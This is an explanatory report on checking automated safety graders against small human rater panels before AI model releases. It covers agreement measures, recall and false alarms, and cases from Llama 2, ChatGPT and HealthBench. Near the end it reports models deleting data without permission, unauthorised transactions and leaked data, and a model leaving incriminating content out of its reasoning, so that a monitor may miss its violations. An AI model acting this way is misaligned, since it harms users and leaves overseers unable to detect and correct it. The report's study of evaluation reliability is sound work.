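# Using agreement with small human rater panels to validate automated graders for AI model releases

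## What it means to let a grader decide a model release

An automated grader is a model that scores or labels another model's responses. Companies that build AI chatbots and agents use graders to estimate how often a new version gives unsafe responses, and so to decide whether to release it. Because a grader can be wrong, companies often check it first by having a few people rate a sample of responses and comparing their ratings with the grader's. If the two agree well, the company relies on the grader for the rest of the responses. In 2023, Meta checked the reward models behind its Llama 2 chat models this way, using three raters and a seven-point scale. Checks of a similar size are still common.

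Suppose a developer has a new version of a chatbot ready. Its release gate, the rule a version must satisfy before deployment, is that at most 1% of responses to a set of risky prompts may be violations, meaning responses that break the developer's safety standard. An automated grader has scored 10,000 of the new version's responses. Three people have rated 300 responses, and the grader's verdict matches theirs on 93% of them. Whether the developer should release the version depends on much more than that 93%.

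### Graders, panels and two kinds of error

Graders come in three main kinds. A preference model, or reward model, learns from human choices between pairs of responses and gives each response a score. In the usual training method, if response A scores a and response B scores b, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). This depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score would change no prediction. The scale therefore has no natural point at which a response becomes unsafe, and somebody has to choose a cut-off. A trained classifier learns from examples labelled, for instance, "safe" or "unsafe", and gives a probability for each label. A prompted language model receives written grading instructions with the response and returns a label or a score, often with a short explanation.

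Raters and graders can score responses pairwise, by picking the better of two, or singly, by rating each one alone. Single ratings can also be turned into pairs, as *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did with AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, and the team kept 92 pairs with clear preferences. It estimated that human researchers agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Turning pairwise results into single ratings is harder, because they can show that the new version's responses are better than the old version's without showing whether either version is good enough, which is what a release gate with a fixed limit has to test.

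The 1-to-5 scale in that study is a Likert scale, an ordered rating scale with a fixed number of points. The step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. To count violations, the developer must decide which ratings count as violations. The panel is the group of people who independently rate the same responses, and the validation set is the set of responses that both the panel and the grader have rated. If three people rate the severity of a response as 1, 1 and 4, the average is 2 and the median is 1, yet one of the three may have seen a serious problem. The method of combining ratings is therefore part of the safety standard.

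Small panels and small validation sets are easy to find in recent work. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in reasoning models, compared its graders with three annotators on 80 samples, using a 1-to-5 severity scale, and concluded that the graders were "a reliable proxy for human safety judgments". *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, had two people label each of 90 responses and found that its grader agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time.

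Percentages like this combine two kinds of error that matter very differently for a release. The table breaks down the invented validation set of 300, in which the developer has included more violations than the new version is likely to produce.

| | Panel: violation | Panel: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 14 | 14 |
| Grader does not flag | 6 | 266 |

Recall is the share of true violations that the grader flags, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it leaves alone, here 266 of 280, or 95%. The two columns together give 280 matches in 300, which is the 93% above. Now replace the grader with a program that never flags anything. It misses all 20 violations and gets all 280 acceptable responses right, so it too matches the panel on 280 of 300. The developer would see the same 93% from a grader that catches most violations and from one that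 catches none. (Chance-corrected coefficients exist partly to expose this, and they would separate the two.)

Recall also depends on which labels are treated as the truth. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude Fable 5 assess its own conversations for misuse. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1% (99% specificity). These figures help in deciding whether a cheap monitor can replace an expensive one. But because recall was measured against another classifier, harmful conversations that both missed do not lower the 78%.

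Low specificity inflates the measured violation rate most when violations are rare. Suppose exactly 1% of the new chatbot's responses are violations. Of 10,000 responses, 100 are violations, and the grader flags 70 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only about one flag in eight is correct, and a developer who counted every flag as a violation would report a rate of 5.65%. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describes a worse case from a live product, a set of classroom AI tools from the company MagicSchool. Before the team revised its graders, only 0.6% of flags were correct. The team raised this to 49% with changes that included requiring several runs of the grader to agree on a failure. The revised graders still caught every case in a synthetic set of the worst failures.

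### Why developers use graders at all

The most obvious reason to use a grader is that it rates responses faster than people do and at a small fraction of the price. If a person needs two minutes to rate a response, three people need a total of 30 hours to each rate the validation set of 300, and 1,000 hours to each rate all 10,000 responses. They would need another 1,000 hours for the next version. When the ratings call for a doctor or a specialist in biological weapons, raters are also expensive and hard to find.

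The other attraction of automated grading is repeatability. A developer can apply the same instructions, with the same grader, to last year's version and this year's, whereas the members of a human panel change and may judge differently from day to day. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that evaluate AI, gives scale and consistency as the main advantages of automated grading. It also warns that automating can lead evaluators to favour what a machine can easily score over what they set out to measure. It recommends validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The document deals mostly with tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of how they tend to behave, which include most measurements of violation rates, but none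 of its advice is specific to capability tests.

Repeatability is easy to mistake for accuracy. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release gate for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. One low-cost grader in that work gave well-formed verdicts with plausible explanations, but it separated good answers from bad ones barely better than chance. The developers could not tell this from the verdicts alone and discovered it only when they compared the verdicts with reference labels.

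### Choosing, tracking, certifying

How good a grader has to be depends on how the developer uses its scores. A team choosing the most promising of a dozen candidate versions during development only needs the grader to put them in roughly the right order, and later checks can catch a wrong choice. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which offers a testing method for applications built on language models, recommends graders primarily for this kind of screening and for regression testing (rerunning fixed cases to see whether a change has broken anything). It advises against using a grader as the final certifier of a high-stakes decision.

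Reporting a trend from one version to the next also requires the grader to err at the same rates on both versions. Suppose the old chatbot's true violation rate was 2% and the new one's is 1%. A grader with the recall and specificity in the table would flag 6.3% of the old version's responses and 5.65% of the new version's. Both figures are far too high and the improvement looks much smaller than it is, but the direction is right. Now suppose the new version also has a true violation rate of 2%, but words its unsafe responses in a way that cuts the grader's recall from 70% to 40%. The grader would flag 5.7% of its responses, and the developer would report almost the same progress.

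Certifying a model version means claiming that its violation rate is below an absolute limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, treat this as a statistical test. The developer assumes that the failure rate is at or above the tolerated level, and certifies the model only if the data give strong enough evidence against that assumption. The test keeps the chance of certifying an unsafe model below a figure fixed beforehand, such as 5%. People label a small set of responses, which the developer uses to estimate how often the grader catches failures and how often it raises false alarms. The grader labels a far larger set, and the test accounts for both the grader's errors and the uncertainty in its estimated error rates. One of the paper's illustrations uses 100 human labels, 10,000 grader labels and a tolerated failure rate of 25%, far above the 1% in the invented case.

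Gates in actual use tend to be simpler. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a build of a language-model application meets the safety condition if at least 95% of test interactions pass checks for prompt injection and harmful intent. A pass rate under 66.5% triggers a rollback to the earlier build, and a result in between goes to a person. The paper describes the 95% line as "near-zero tolerance" for failures, although a build that failed one interaction in twenty would meet it. That limit may be reasonable for this product, but it shows that the release decision depends heavily on where the limit is set, apart from whether the measurement is accurate.

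### The argument from agreement to release

In safety engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument that a system is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) stresses that such arguments depend on premises that developers should state and justify. Developers who rely on a grader seldom set out their full argument, which would run as follows.

1. The panel's ratings track the safety property that the standard is about.
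2. The grader's verdicts match the panel's closely enough, above all on violations.
3. The match holds for the new version's responses.
4. The new version's score, allowing for sampling error, lies on the safe side of the threshold.

Therefore the new version meets the standard, at a stated violation rate and a stated level of confidence.

Agreement between a grader and human raters is evidence for premise 2 and little else. A panel without medical training might accept a confident answer about the dose of a drug, and a grader might accept it too. They would agree perfectly, but the dose could still be wrong. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, makes the general point that high agreement does not establish that people and graders are rating the same thing. Statistical methods alone do not solve this problem. Feng and colleagues treat the human label as the truth,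 and so does Kim, who concedes that in many clinical settings this is a pragmatic choice because the reliability of the human ratings is itself uncertain.

Even premise 2 needs more support than a single average. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the same task, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who averaged those figures would get a respectable number and miss that the grader was nearly useless on some aspects. If a release depends on one of those aspects, the developer should look at the agreement for that aspect instead of the average.

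Premise 3, which concerns where the validation responses came from, is the easiest for developers to overlook. In the test by Feng and colleagues, the human-labelled and grader-labelled responses are samples of the same model's output, so the test satisfies the premise by design. Developers are often less strict in practice. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), which proposes a safety training method, justifies its choice of GPT-4o as safety grader partly by citing earlier work that found over 80% agreement with human judges. That agreement is some evidence about the grader, but weaker evidence about how it handles a newly trained model's responses, because the earlier work included none of them.

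Sampling error, the concern of premise 4, remains even with 10,000 responses from each version. The invented trend falls from 6.3% to 5.65%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty.

### What the guidance asks for

Developers do make consequential decisions on evidence of this kind. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) states that safety evaluations inform whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards accompany it, and what the next round of safety training should address. It also states that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built, and that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

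In a related area, Anthropic's 2026 call for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing, backed by $5 million in grants, asked applicants to validate their graders against subject-matter experts. The accompanying guidance, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, tells researchers to calibrate graders against expert labels, report the agreement, and read a sample of the transcripts themselves. It lists missing human validation among the common faults, along with using models to grade themselves or related models. It doesn't set a minimum level of agreement or say how many items experts should label. It suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests, but these figures are for the evaluation as a whole.

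This omission is common. Kim finds no widely adopted method for deciding how many items people should review. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance from the US standards institute, says that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". A fair reason not to publish one universal number is that grader reliability can vary widely. *AGO AI Quality Gate* found that it ranged from almost nothing to moderately good across models and subject areas, and therefore recommends setting new thresholds for each deployment.

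Some researchers do fix a required level of agreement in advance. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a study of lying by AI agents, required every candidate grader to reach a chance-corrected agreement of 0.70 with human labels, and to have no more than 15% of its "lie" verdicts overruled by the human consensus. Candidates had to pass on two sets of 30 items, one of which the researchers labelled only after they had fixed the grading instructions. Two models passed. This test is stricter than most, and the set labelled later guards against tuning the grader to its own test. However, the 15% limit applies to false accusations, and there is no separate limit on the share of lies a grader may miss. That matters when a grader decides a release, because the violations it misses reach users.

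## How developers have checked graders against small panels

Llama 2-Chat, the chat version of Meta's Llama 2, went through five rounds of training on human preferences before its release in 2023. Annotators wrote prompts, picked the better of two responses and noted how much better it was. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *LLAMA 2* that Meta collected about 1.4 million such comparisons in weekly batches. Meta used these comparisons and some public data to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

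Meta used the reward models both to train the chat model and to evaluate it. In training, the chat model wrote several answers to each prompt, and Meta trained the next version on the one the reward model scored highest. Within each round, the team compared candidate versions by how much their reward scores had risen, and people later evaluated the major versions.

Meta also wanted to use the score of a single response as a measure of its quality. Training on pairs determines only the differences between scores, so the team checked the scores against human ratings.

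### The plot behind "well calibrated"

For this check, Meta collected one set of test prompts for helpfulness and another for safety. Three annotators rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 7, with 7 the best. For each set, Meta plotted the average reward score at each rating, with a shaded band of one standard deviation on either side. Based on these plots, Touvron and colleagues called the reward models "well calibrated" with human preferences and concluded that the scores could be used for single responses.

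A rising line in such a plot means that responses people like better also get higher scores on average, even though the reward model learned only from comparisons between pairs of responses. That is most of what a developer needs to compare two candidate versions by their average score over many prompts.

A release gate depends on individual errors, which an average can hide. Suppose people gave a rating of 2 to ten responses, and the reward model scored seven of them at 0.05 and three at 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a suitably low average of 0.32. Suppose it also scored nine of ten responses rated 6 at 0.95 and the tenth at 0.05, for an average of 0.86. The line between the two points would rise steeply, yet three of the ten bad responses got the same score as most of the good ones. The shaded band would be wide (the standard deviation at a rating of 2 is about 0.41), and a careful reader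 might take that as a warning. But the band would not show whether the spread came from a few serious mistakes or many small ones.

Scores bunched like this at both ends of the scale when Meta trained its helpfulness reward model to score clearly different responses further apart. Touvron and colleagues cited this as a reason for future work on calibrating the rewards.

"Calibrated" usually has a stricter meaning too. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. An equivalent check of a safety grader would group responses by score and find what share of each group people consider unsafe. Meta instead grouped responses by human rating and averaged the scores in each group. Converting one result into the other requires knowing how many responses received each rating and how their scores were spread. The paper's two descriptions of the check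 omit the number of responses, the agreement among the three annotators and the way Meta combined their ratings. They also do not define which of the seven ratings would count as a violation, so a reader cannot work out how many violations the safety reward model missed.

### The same grader as a filter

The paper reports error rates for the safety reward model elsewhere, in its account of training. In the last stage, Meta rewarded the chat model with the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and with the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 cut-off had a precision of 0.89, meaning that 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe, and a recall of 0.55. For every 100 unsafe responses, it caught 55, missed 45 and wrongly flagged about seven safe ones.

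Meta used this cut-off for training and not to decide on the release, so the 45 misses are not violations that a release check let through. A miss also did less harm in training, because Meta applied the safety score to every prompt with a risk tag, whatever the score was. With the cut-off at 0.5, the safety reward model caught 90.4% of unsafe responses, up from 73.0% before Meta added a training term for telling safe responses from unsafe ones. Meta reported no matching figure for false alarms in that comparison. The same grader can therefore miss a tenth of the violations or almost half of them, depending on the cut-off. A plot of average scores would look identical in both cases, so these figures are useful alongside it.

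The precision of 0.89 depends heavily on the share of unsafe responses in the test data. In Meta's safety comparisons, both responses were unsafe 35% of the time and exactly one was unsafe 18% of the time, so 44% of all responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the filter flagged about 5% of acceptable responses. If a filter with those error rates were applied to a chatbot with a violation rate of 1%, fewer than one in ten of its flags would be correct.

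### Guards against a biased grader

Touvron and colleagues recognised that a score can stop being a good measure once a model is trained to raise it. As one precaution, they also scored the chat model with a more general reward model trained on various public datasets. They saw no divergence between the two sets of scores. However, Meta's own reward models had also been trained partly on public preference data, so the graders may have missed some of the same flaws, which agreement between them would not reveal.

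Meta also worried that its reward models would favour its own chatbot. On 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts, they scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT more than half the time from the third round onwards. The team then used GPT-4 to judge the same comparison, with the responses in random order. Llama 2-Chat's advantage was smaller under GPT-4, but the latest version still had a win rate above 60%.

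GPT-4 had no obvious reason to favour Meta, but it was a weak substitute for Meta's annotators. In a separate test, it picked the same response as they did in only 58.1% of safety comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Many of those comparisons were close, and Meta's own safety reward model agreed with the annotators only 64.5% of the time overall, but 94.3% of the time when they had rated one response "significantly better".

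As a last check for regressions, Meta included responses from both the new and previous versions in the next round of annotation, which gave it a human comparison on fresh prompts at no extra cost. Like any pairwise comparison, this could reveal a regression but could not establish that either version was safe.

### What people rated before the release

Meta used human ratings for its absolute measure of safety. It collected adversarial prompts, including 1,351 single messages and 623 longer conversations. Three annotators rated each response on a five-point scale, where 1 was a severe safety violation and 2 a mild or moderate one. Ratings of 3 to 5 meant no violation, with 5 for the most helpful responses. Meta counted a response as a violation if at least two of the three annotators gave it a 1 or a 2.

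The 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat had a violation rate of 4.45% on this test, or about 88 responses if it answered every prompt. Falcon, a rival open model, had a similar rate, 3.88%, but a much lower average rating. Its answers were often a sentence or two long, and annotators gave many of them a 3 for being safe but unhelpful. Models with similar violation rates can therefore have different average ratings even when the same people supply both, which is another reason not to judge a safety grader by average ratings. Touvron and colleagues warn that the test's safety standards probably favoured their model.

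The annotators agreed closely, as Meta measured with Gwet's AC2, an agreement coefficient for ordered ratings where 1 means perfect agreement. The coefficient ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across batches and averaged 0.92 on responses from Llama 2-Chat. It was lower for models with many violations, which is expected because it tends to be high when almost all responses belong in the same category.

For helpfulness, AC2 was only 0.37 to 0.55. Annotators compared two responses side by side on a seven-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The reward-model check was separate. It also used three people and a seven-point scale, but they rated the quality of answers instead of comparing them. None of the AC2 figures measures agreement between a reward model and people.

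Meta had also tried five annotators for the side-by-side comparisons and found no significant change in the results or in the agreement. This is a fair argument for using three to estimate a win rate over about 4,000 prompts, because individual mistakes largely average out. It is much weaker support for relying on three people to recognise a rare violation, where the verdict on each response matters.

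Meta did not base the release on the reward models and the panel alone. More than 350 people also took part in red teaming, in which testers try to provoke unsafe answers. Over several rounds with the smallest model, the number of successful prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had enough time to red-team it, although the paper already included the panel's results for that version.

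### Two sets of scores for sensitive conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports both automated scores on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas and the results of a review in which psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses.

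The table shows both. The third column of figures is calculated from the first two. For example, if compliance rises from 27% to 92%, the share of non-compliant responses drops from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%.

| | Automated compliance, August GPT-5 | Automated compliance, October GPT-5 | Fall in non-compliant responses | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
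| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 89% | 39% (677 responses) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 52% (630 responses) |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 94% | 42% (507 responses) |

The automated scores compare the new model with the previous version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model, so the gap between their results doesn't necessarily mean that the grader was far more generous. If GPT-4o handled these conversations better than the August version of GPT-5 did, the clinicians would have found a smaller improvement even if the grader made no mistakes. The two sets of conversations may also have differed in difficulty.

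OpenAI could check this by running the grader on the clinicians' 1,800 responses and counting the matches, misses and false alarms. Neither the announcement nor the accompanying *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports such a comparison. The addendum, part of the developer's description of the model's safety tests, states that language models graded the responses.

OpenAI reported that the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. This figure doesn't measure the grader's performance, but it does show that one clinician's label is a rather uncertain standard for judging the grader.

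OpenAI also defines a good response differently in the two documents. The announcement gives 92% as the share of responses to mental health emergencies that comply with OpenAI's "desired behaviors", while the addendum gives almost the same number, 0.926, as the share without disallowed content. A reply to someone with delusions could contain nothing disallowed and still be poor care. Before a panel can check the grader, the developer has to decide which of these two properties the panel should rate.

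Independent researchers have begun to test automated graders of chatbot safety in mental health. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compares an automated evaluation of chatbots' responses to suicide risk with expert clinicians' safety ratings. It describes the field as still lacking a validated automated benchmark.

### HealthBench and the limits of matching doctors

Experts often help write a test. For example, more than 80 licensed mental health experts contributed to the benchmark in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Good criteria are of limited use if a grader applies them wrongly, and checking the grader requires a separate comparison.

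OpenAI compared an automated grader with doctors for HealthBench, its 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. The grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether a response meets each of a list of medical criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

The data behind this check are far larger than a typical validation set, with 29,511 judgements on 3,671 conversations. For each judgement, two to five physicians marked whether a response met a criterion. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on training medical language models, used the same data to test a different grader, the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B.

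That test used macro F1. For a single label, F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". It gives the rarer label as much weight as the common one, which makes it harder to score well by ignoring the rare label. In the invented validation set of 300 responses, the grader that caught 14 of 20 violations and the program that never flags anything both match the panel 93% of the time, but the grader has a macro F1 of about 0.77 and the program has 0.48 (counting its F1 for violations as zero).

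Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels. Physicians scored 0.672 when the researchers compared each of them with the others who had rated the same response. By this standard, the grader was at least as good as a physician, but the standard becomes easier to meet the more the physicians disagree with one another.

Graders that pass this kind of check can still produce very different scores. *MeditronFO* used Gemma-4-31B and a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to grade answers from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and compared the results with the scores OpenAI had published with GPT-4.1 as the grader. "Hard" is a subset of difficult conversations, and "Consensus" uses only the 34 general criteria that apply across many conversations.

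| Grader | Full HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

A gate that required 55 points on the full benchmark would reject the model with GPT-4.1 as the grader and accept it with either of the other graders. The graders did not score identical answers, because OpenAI and the *MeditronFO* team each ran the model themselves. But the team used the model's lowest reasoning setting, and with Gemma-4-31B as the grader, the model still scored higher on the full benchmark and on Hard than OpenAI had reported for the highest setting. The team reasonably attributes the gap to the graders.

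The physician data cover only the consensus criteria, so they could not have revealed most of this. Gemma-4-31B was stricter than GPT-4.1 on those criteria and more lenient on the ones written for individual conversations. No single correction can fix both differences, so *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same grader has scored them. Its results also show why a developer should check the grader on every kind of criterion that counts towards the score.

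A much smaller check in the same paper does break the errors down by type. A clinician reviewed 60 questions and answers from an early version of the training data and found four unsafe recommendations. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B each caught two of the four. On a set of broader quality criteria, the chance-corrected agreement between Gemini's ratings and the clinician's was 0.61, which would look respectable if it were the only figure published. Four cases are far too few to estimate recall precisely, but readers can see this because the paper gives the counts.

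### What a current system card discloses

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests on a much larger scale than those for Llama 2. OpenAI now requires some of them, the alignment evaluations, before staff can use a model like Astra widely. For responses to risky prompts, the main measure is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which neither the response nor the model's actions break OpenAI's policies. Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

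OpenAI warns readers not to compare these scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change over time. It would therefore need to repeat any human check of last year's grader after such a change. The sections that report the safe completion rates omit how many people checked the current graders, how many responses they rated, any measure of agreement, and separate rates for misses and false alarms. OpenAI may well have run these checks internally, but an outside reader cannot judge from those sections how far to trust a small difference between two models.

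The card discloses more about the weaknesses of HealthBench. OpenAI believes the benchmark is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models and recommends a newer version for measuring further progress. It also adjusts the scores for length, because longer answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria. After adjustment, Astra scored 58.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 57.0. This 1.3-point difference is much smaller than the 6.9-point difference between the scores that GPT-4.1 and Gemma-4-31B gave the same model.

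One of the card's main alignment results could reflect lower monitor recall instead of better behaviour. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and had an automated monitor look for misaligned behaviour, such as deleting data without permission. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. It judged the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's violations as of Sol's, it would raise about half as many flags for Astra even if both models misbehaved equally often.

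Other results make a real improvement likely. OpenAI found that in simulated workplaces, harmful outcomes such as unauthorised transactions and leaked data fell from 18.8% of cases with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with Astra. But to find out how much of the drop in flags was real, OpenAI would need people to review a sample of each model's unflagged tasks.

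## Measuring agreement on a rating scale

Developers measure agreement between a grader and a panel in several ways. Meta used AC2 to measure agreement among its annotators, and other teams report a percentage, a correlation or kappa. The same ratings can produce a value near 1 on one measure and near 0 on another.

### A grader that is always one point too high

Suppose a panel rates 400 responses on a five-point scale like Meta's safety scale, where ratings of 1 and 2 are violations. The panel gives 100 responses each of the ratings 1, 2, 3 and 4. The grader always scores one point higher than the panel. It scores the panel's 1s as 2s and still flags them, but it scores the panel's 2s as 3s and passes them, so it misses 100 of the 200 violations.

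Pearson's correlation between the two sets of ratings is exactly 1. It is the covariance of the ratings divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it measures how close the points on a graph of one set against the other lie to an upward-sloping straight line. The line can have any upward slope and any intercept, so adding a point to every score doesn't change the correlation. Percent agreement, also known as exact match, is the share of responses whose two ratings are the same, which here is 0%.

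A high correlation is good evidence that a grader ranks responses much as people do, but poor evidence that it places them on the same side of a fixed cut-off. *AnswerCarefully* (2025), which presents a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, reports that GPT-4's safety ratings had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.55 with the average of three annotators when GPT-4 saw no reference answers. Pairs of annotators had correlations of 0.56 to 0.70. Based on correlations like these, the team considered automated grading reliable enough to report violation rates, even though these depend on which side of the cut-off each response falls.

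Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) tested for both properties in *Judge's Verdict*. They had 54 models grade the accuracy of 1,994 answers that three experts had each scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. Thirty-six models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. Only 27 of those 36 also agreed with individual experts, as measured by kappa, about as well as the experts agreed with one another, or better. In the paper's illustration of the difference, a grader that always scores 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45.

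### Correcting for chance and crediting near misses

Percent agreement would have exposed the grader that scores too high, but it counts matches that two raters would reach by chance. Most agreement coefficients therefore take the form (A − E)/(1 − E), where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate E.

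For Cohen's kappa, E is the agreement expected if the two raters each used the categories as often as before but rated independently of each other. It equals the product of the two raters' shares for each category, summed over all categories. In the example, the only ratings that both raters use are 2, 3 and 4, and each rater gives each of these to a quarter of the responses, so E is 3 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.19. Since A is 0, kappa is −0.23. This can seem harsh for a grader that is never more than a point out, because plain kappa treats a 2 against a 3 as no better than a 1 against a 5.

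Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata* (Klein, 2018) gives the formulas for this and several other coefficients. For ratings i and j on a scale from 1 to m, the credit is 1 − (|i − j|/(m − 1))^a. A one-point difference on a five-point scale gets 0.75 with linear weights (a = 1) and 0.94 with quadratic weights (a = 2). Applying the weights to both A and E gives a linear kappa of 0.33 and a quadratic kappa of 0.71 for the example.

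The quadratic figure fairly describes how close the ratings are, but it is a misleading guide to safety. Ratings of 4 and 5 earn the same credit as ratings of 2 and 3, although only the second pair falls on opposite sides of the cut-off between a violation and an acceptable response. A developer with a fixed cut-off should therefore also label each rating "violation" or "acceptable" and compare the labels. In the example, this gives a kappa of 0.50 and a recall of 50%.

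The same problem can arise with categories. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in South Asian languages, used GPT-4o to label responses as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. GPT-4o's kappa with human annotators was 0.64, rising to 0.67 with partial credit for near misses such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe". *IndicSafe* infers that many of the differences came from borderline cases. That may be right, but a rise of 0.03 is weak evidence for it. A release decision can also depend on borderline cases.

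Cohen's kappa compares two raters. For a panel of three, the usual approach is to average the observed agreement over all pairs. Fleiss's kappa does this and calculates E from each category's share of all raters' combined ratings. Krippendorff's alpha is nearly the same calculation with a small correction for sample size. It accepts weights for ordered scales and allows missing ratings, which makes it convenient when each rater sees only some of the responses. It is often written as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement.

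Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed another way to calculate E. If π is the share of all ratings that are "violation", E is 2π(1 − π). The resulting coefficient, AC1, is for unordered categories, and AC2 adds weights for ordered ones. Both work with two or more raters. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to what their users know, used AC2 for ratings from 1 to 5. AC2 was 0.52 to 0.87 among people and 0.74 to 0.85 between the grader and people's combined scores. The team first merged several questions into one score for each aspect of quality, so the grader could have differed from people on individual questions and still matched them on the merged score.

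The intraclass correlation (ICC) is calculated by splitting the variance of the ratings into parts. The absolute agreement version divides the variance between responses by the sum of that variance, the variance between raters' average levels, and the residual variance. The consistency version leaves the variance between raters' average levels out of the sum, so it is not affected by a grader's tendency to score too high. A paper that reports an ICC needs to state which version it used, since in the example absolute agreement is 0.71 and consistency is 1.00.

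The table gives every measure for the grader that is always one point too high.

| Measure | Suits ordered scales | Suits more than two raters | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No | Yes, averaged over pairs | 0% |
| Pearson's correlation | Yes | One pair at a time | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | No | Fleiss's version does | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | Yes | With an extended formula | 0.33 |
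| Weighted kappa, quadratic | Yes | With an extended formula | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | Yes | Yes | 0.67 |
| AC1 | No | Yes | −0.24 |
| AC2, quadratic weights | Yes | Yes | 0.77 |
| ICC, consistency | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Yes | Yes | 0.71 |

Pearson's correlation, the ICC, quadratic weights and simple averages all treat the points on the scale as equally spaced. That assumption can determine which of two models looks better. Suppose model A gets 98 ratings of 5 and two of 1, the rating for a severe violation, while model B gets 85 ratings of 5 and 15 of 4. Model A has the higher average, 4.92 against 4.85, despite its two severe violations. If the scale had given severe violations a value of −10 instead of 1, model A's average would be 4.70 and model B would win, even though no rater changed their mind. The share of responses rated 1 or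 2 does not depend on how the points are spaced.

### When violations are rare

Suppose the panel and the grader label the same 1,000 responses as violations or acceptable. Each flags 40 violations, but they have only 20 in common. They disagree on 40 responses and agree on 960, so percent agreement is 96% even though the grader misses half of the violations the panel flagged.

For kappa, E is 0.04² + 0.96², or 0.923, because two independent raters who each flag 4% of responses will both leave most responses unflagged. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.923), which is 0.48. For AC1, E is 2 × 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.077, and the coefficient is 0.96.

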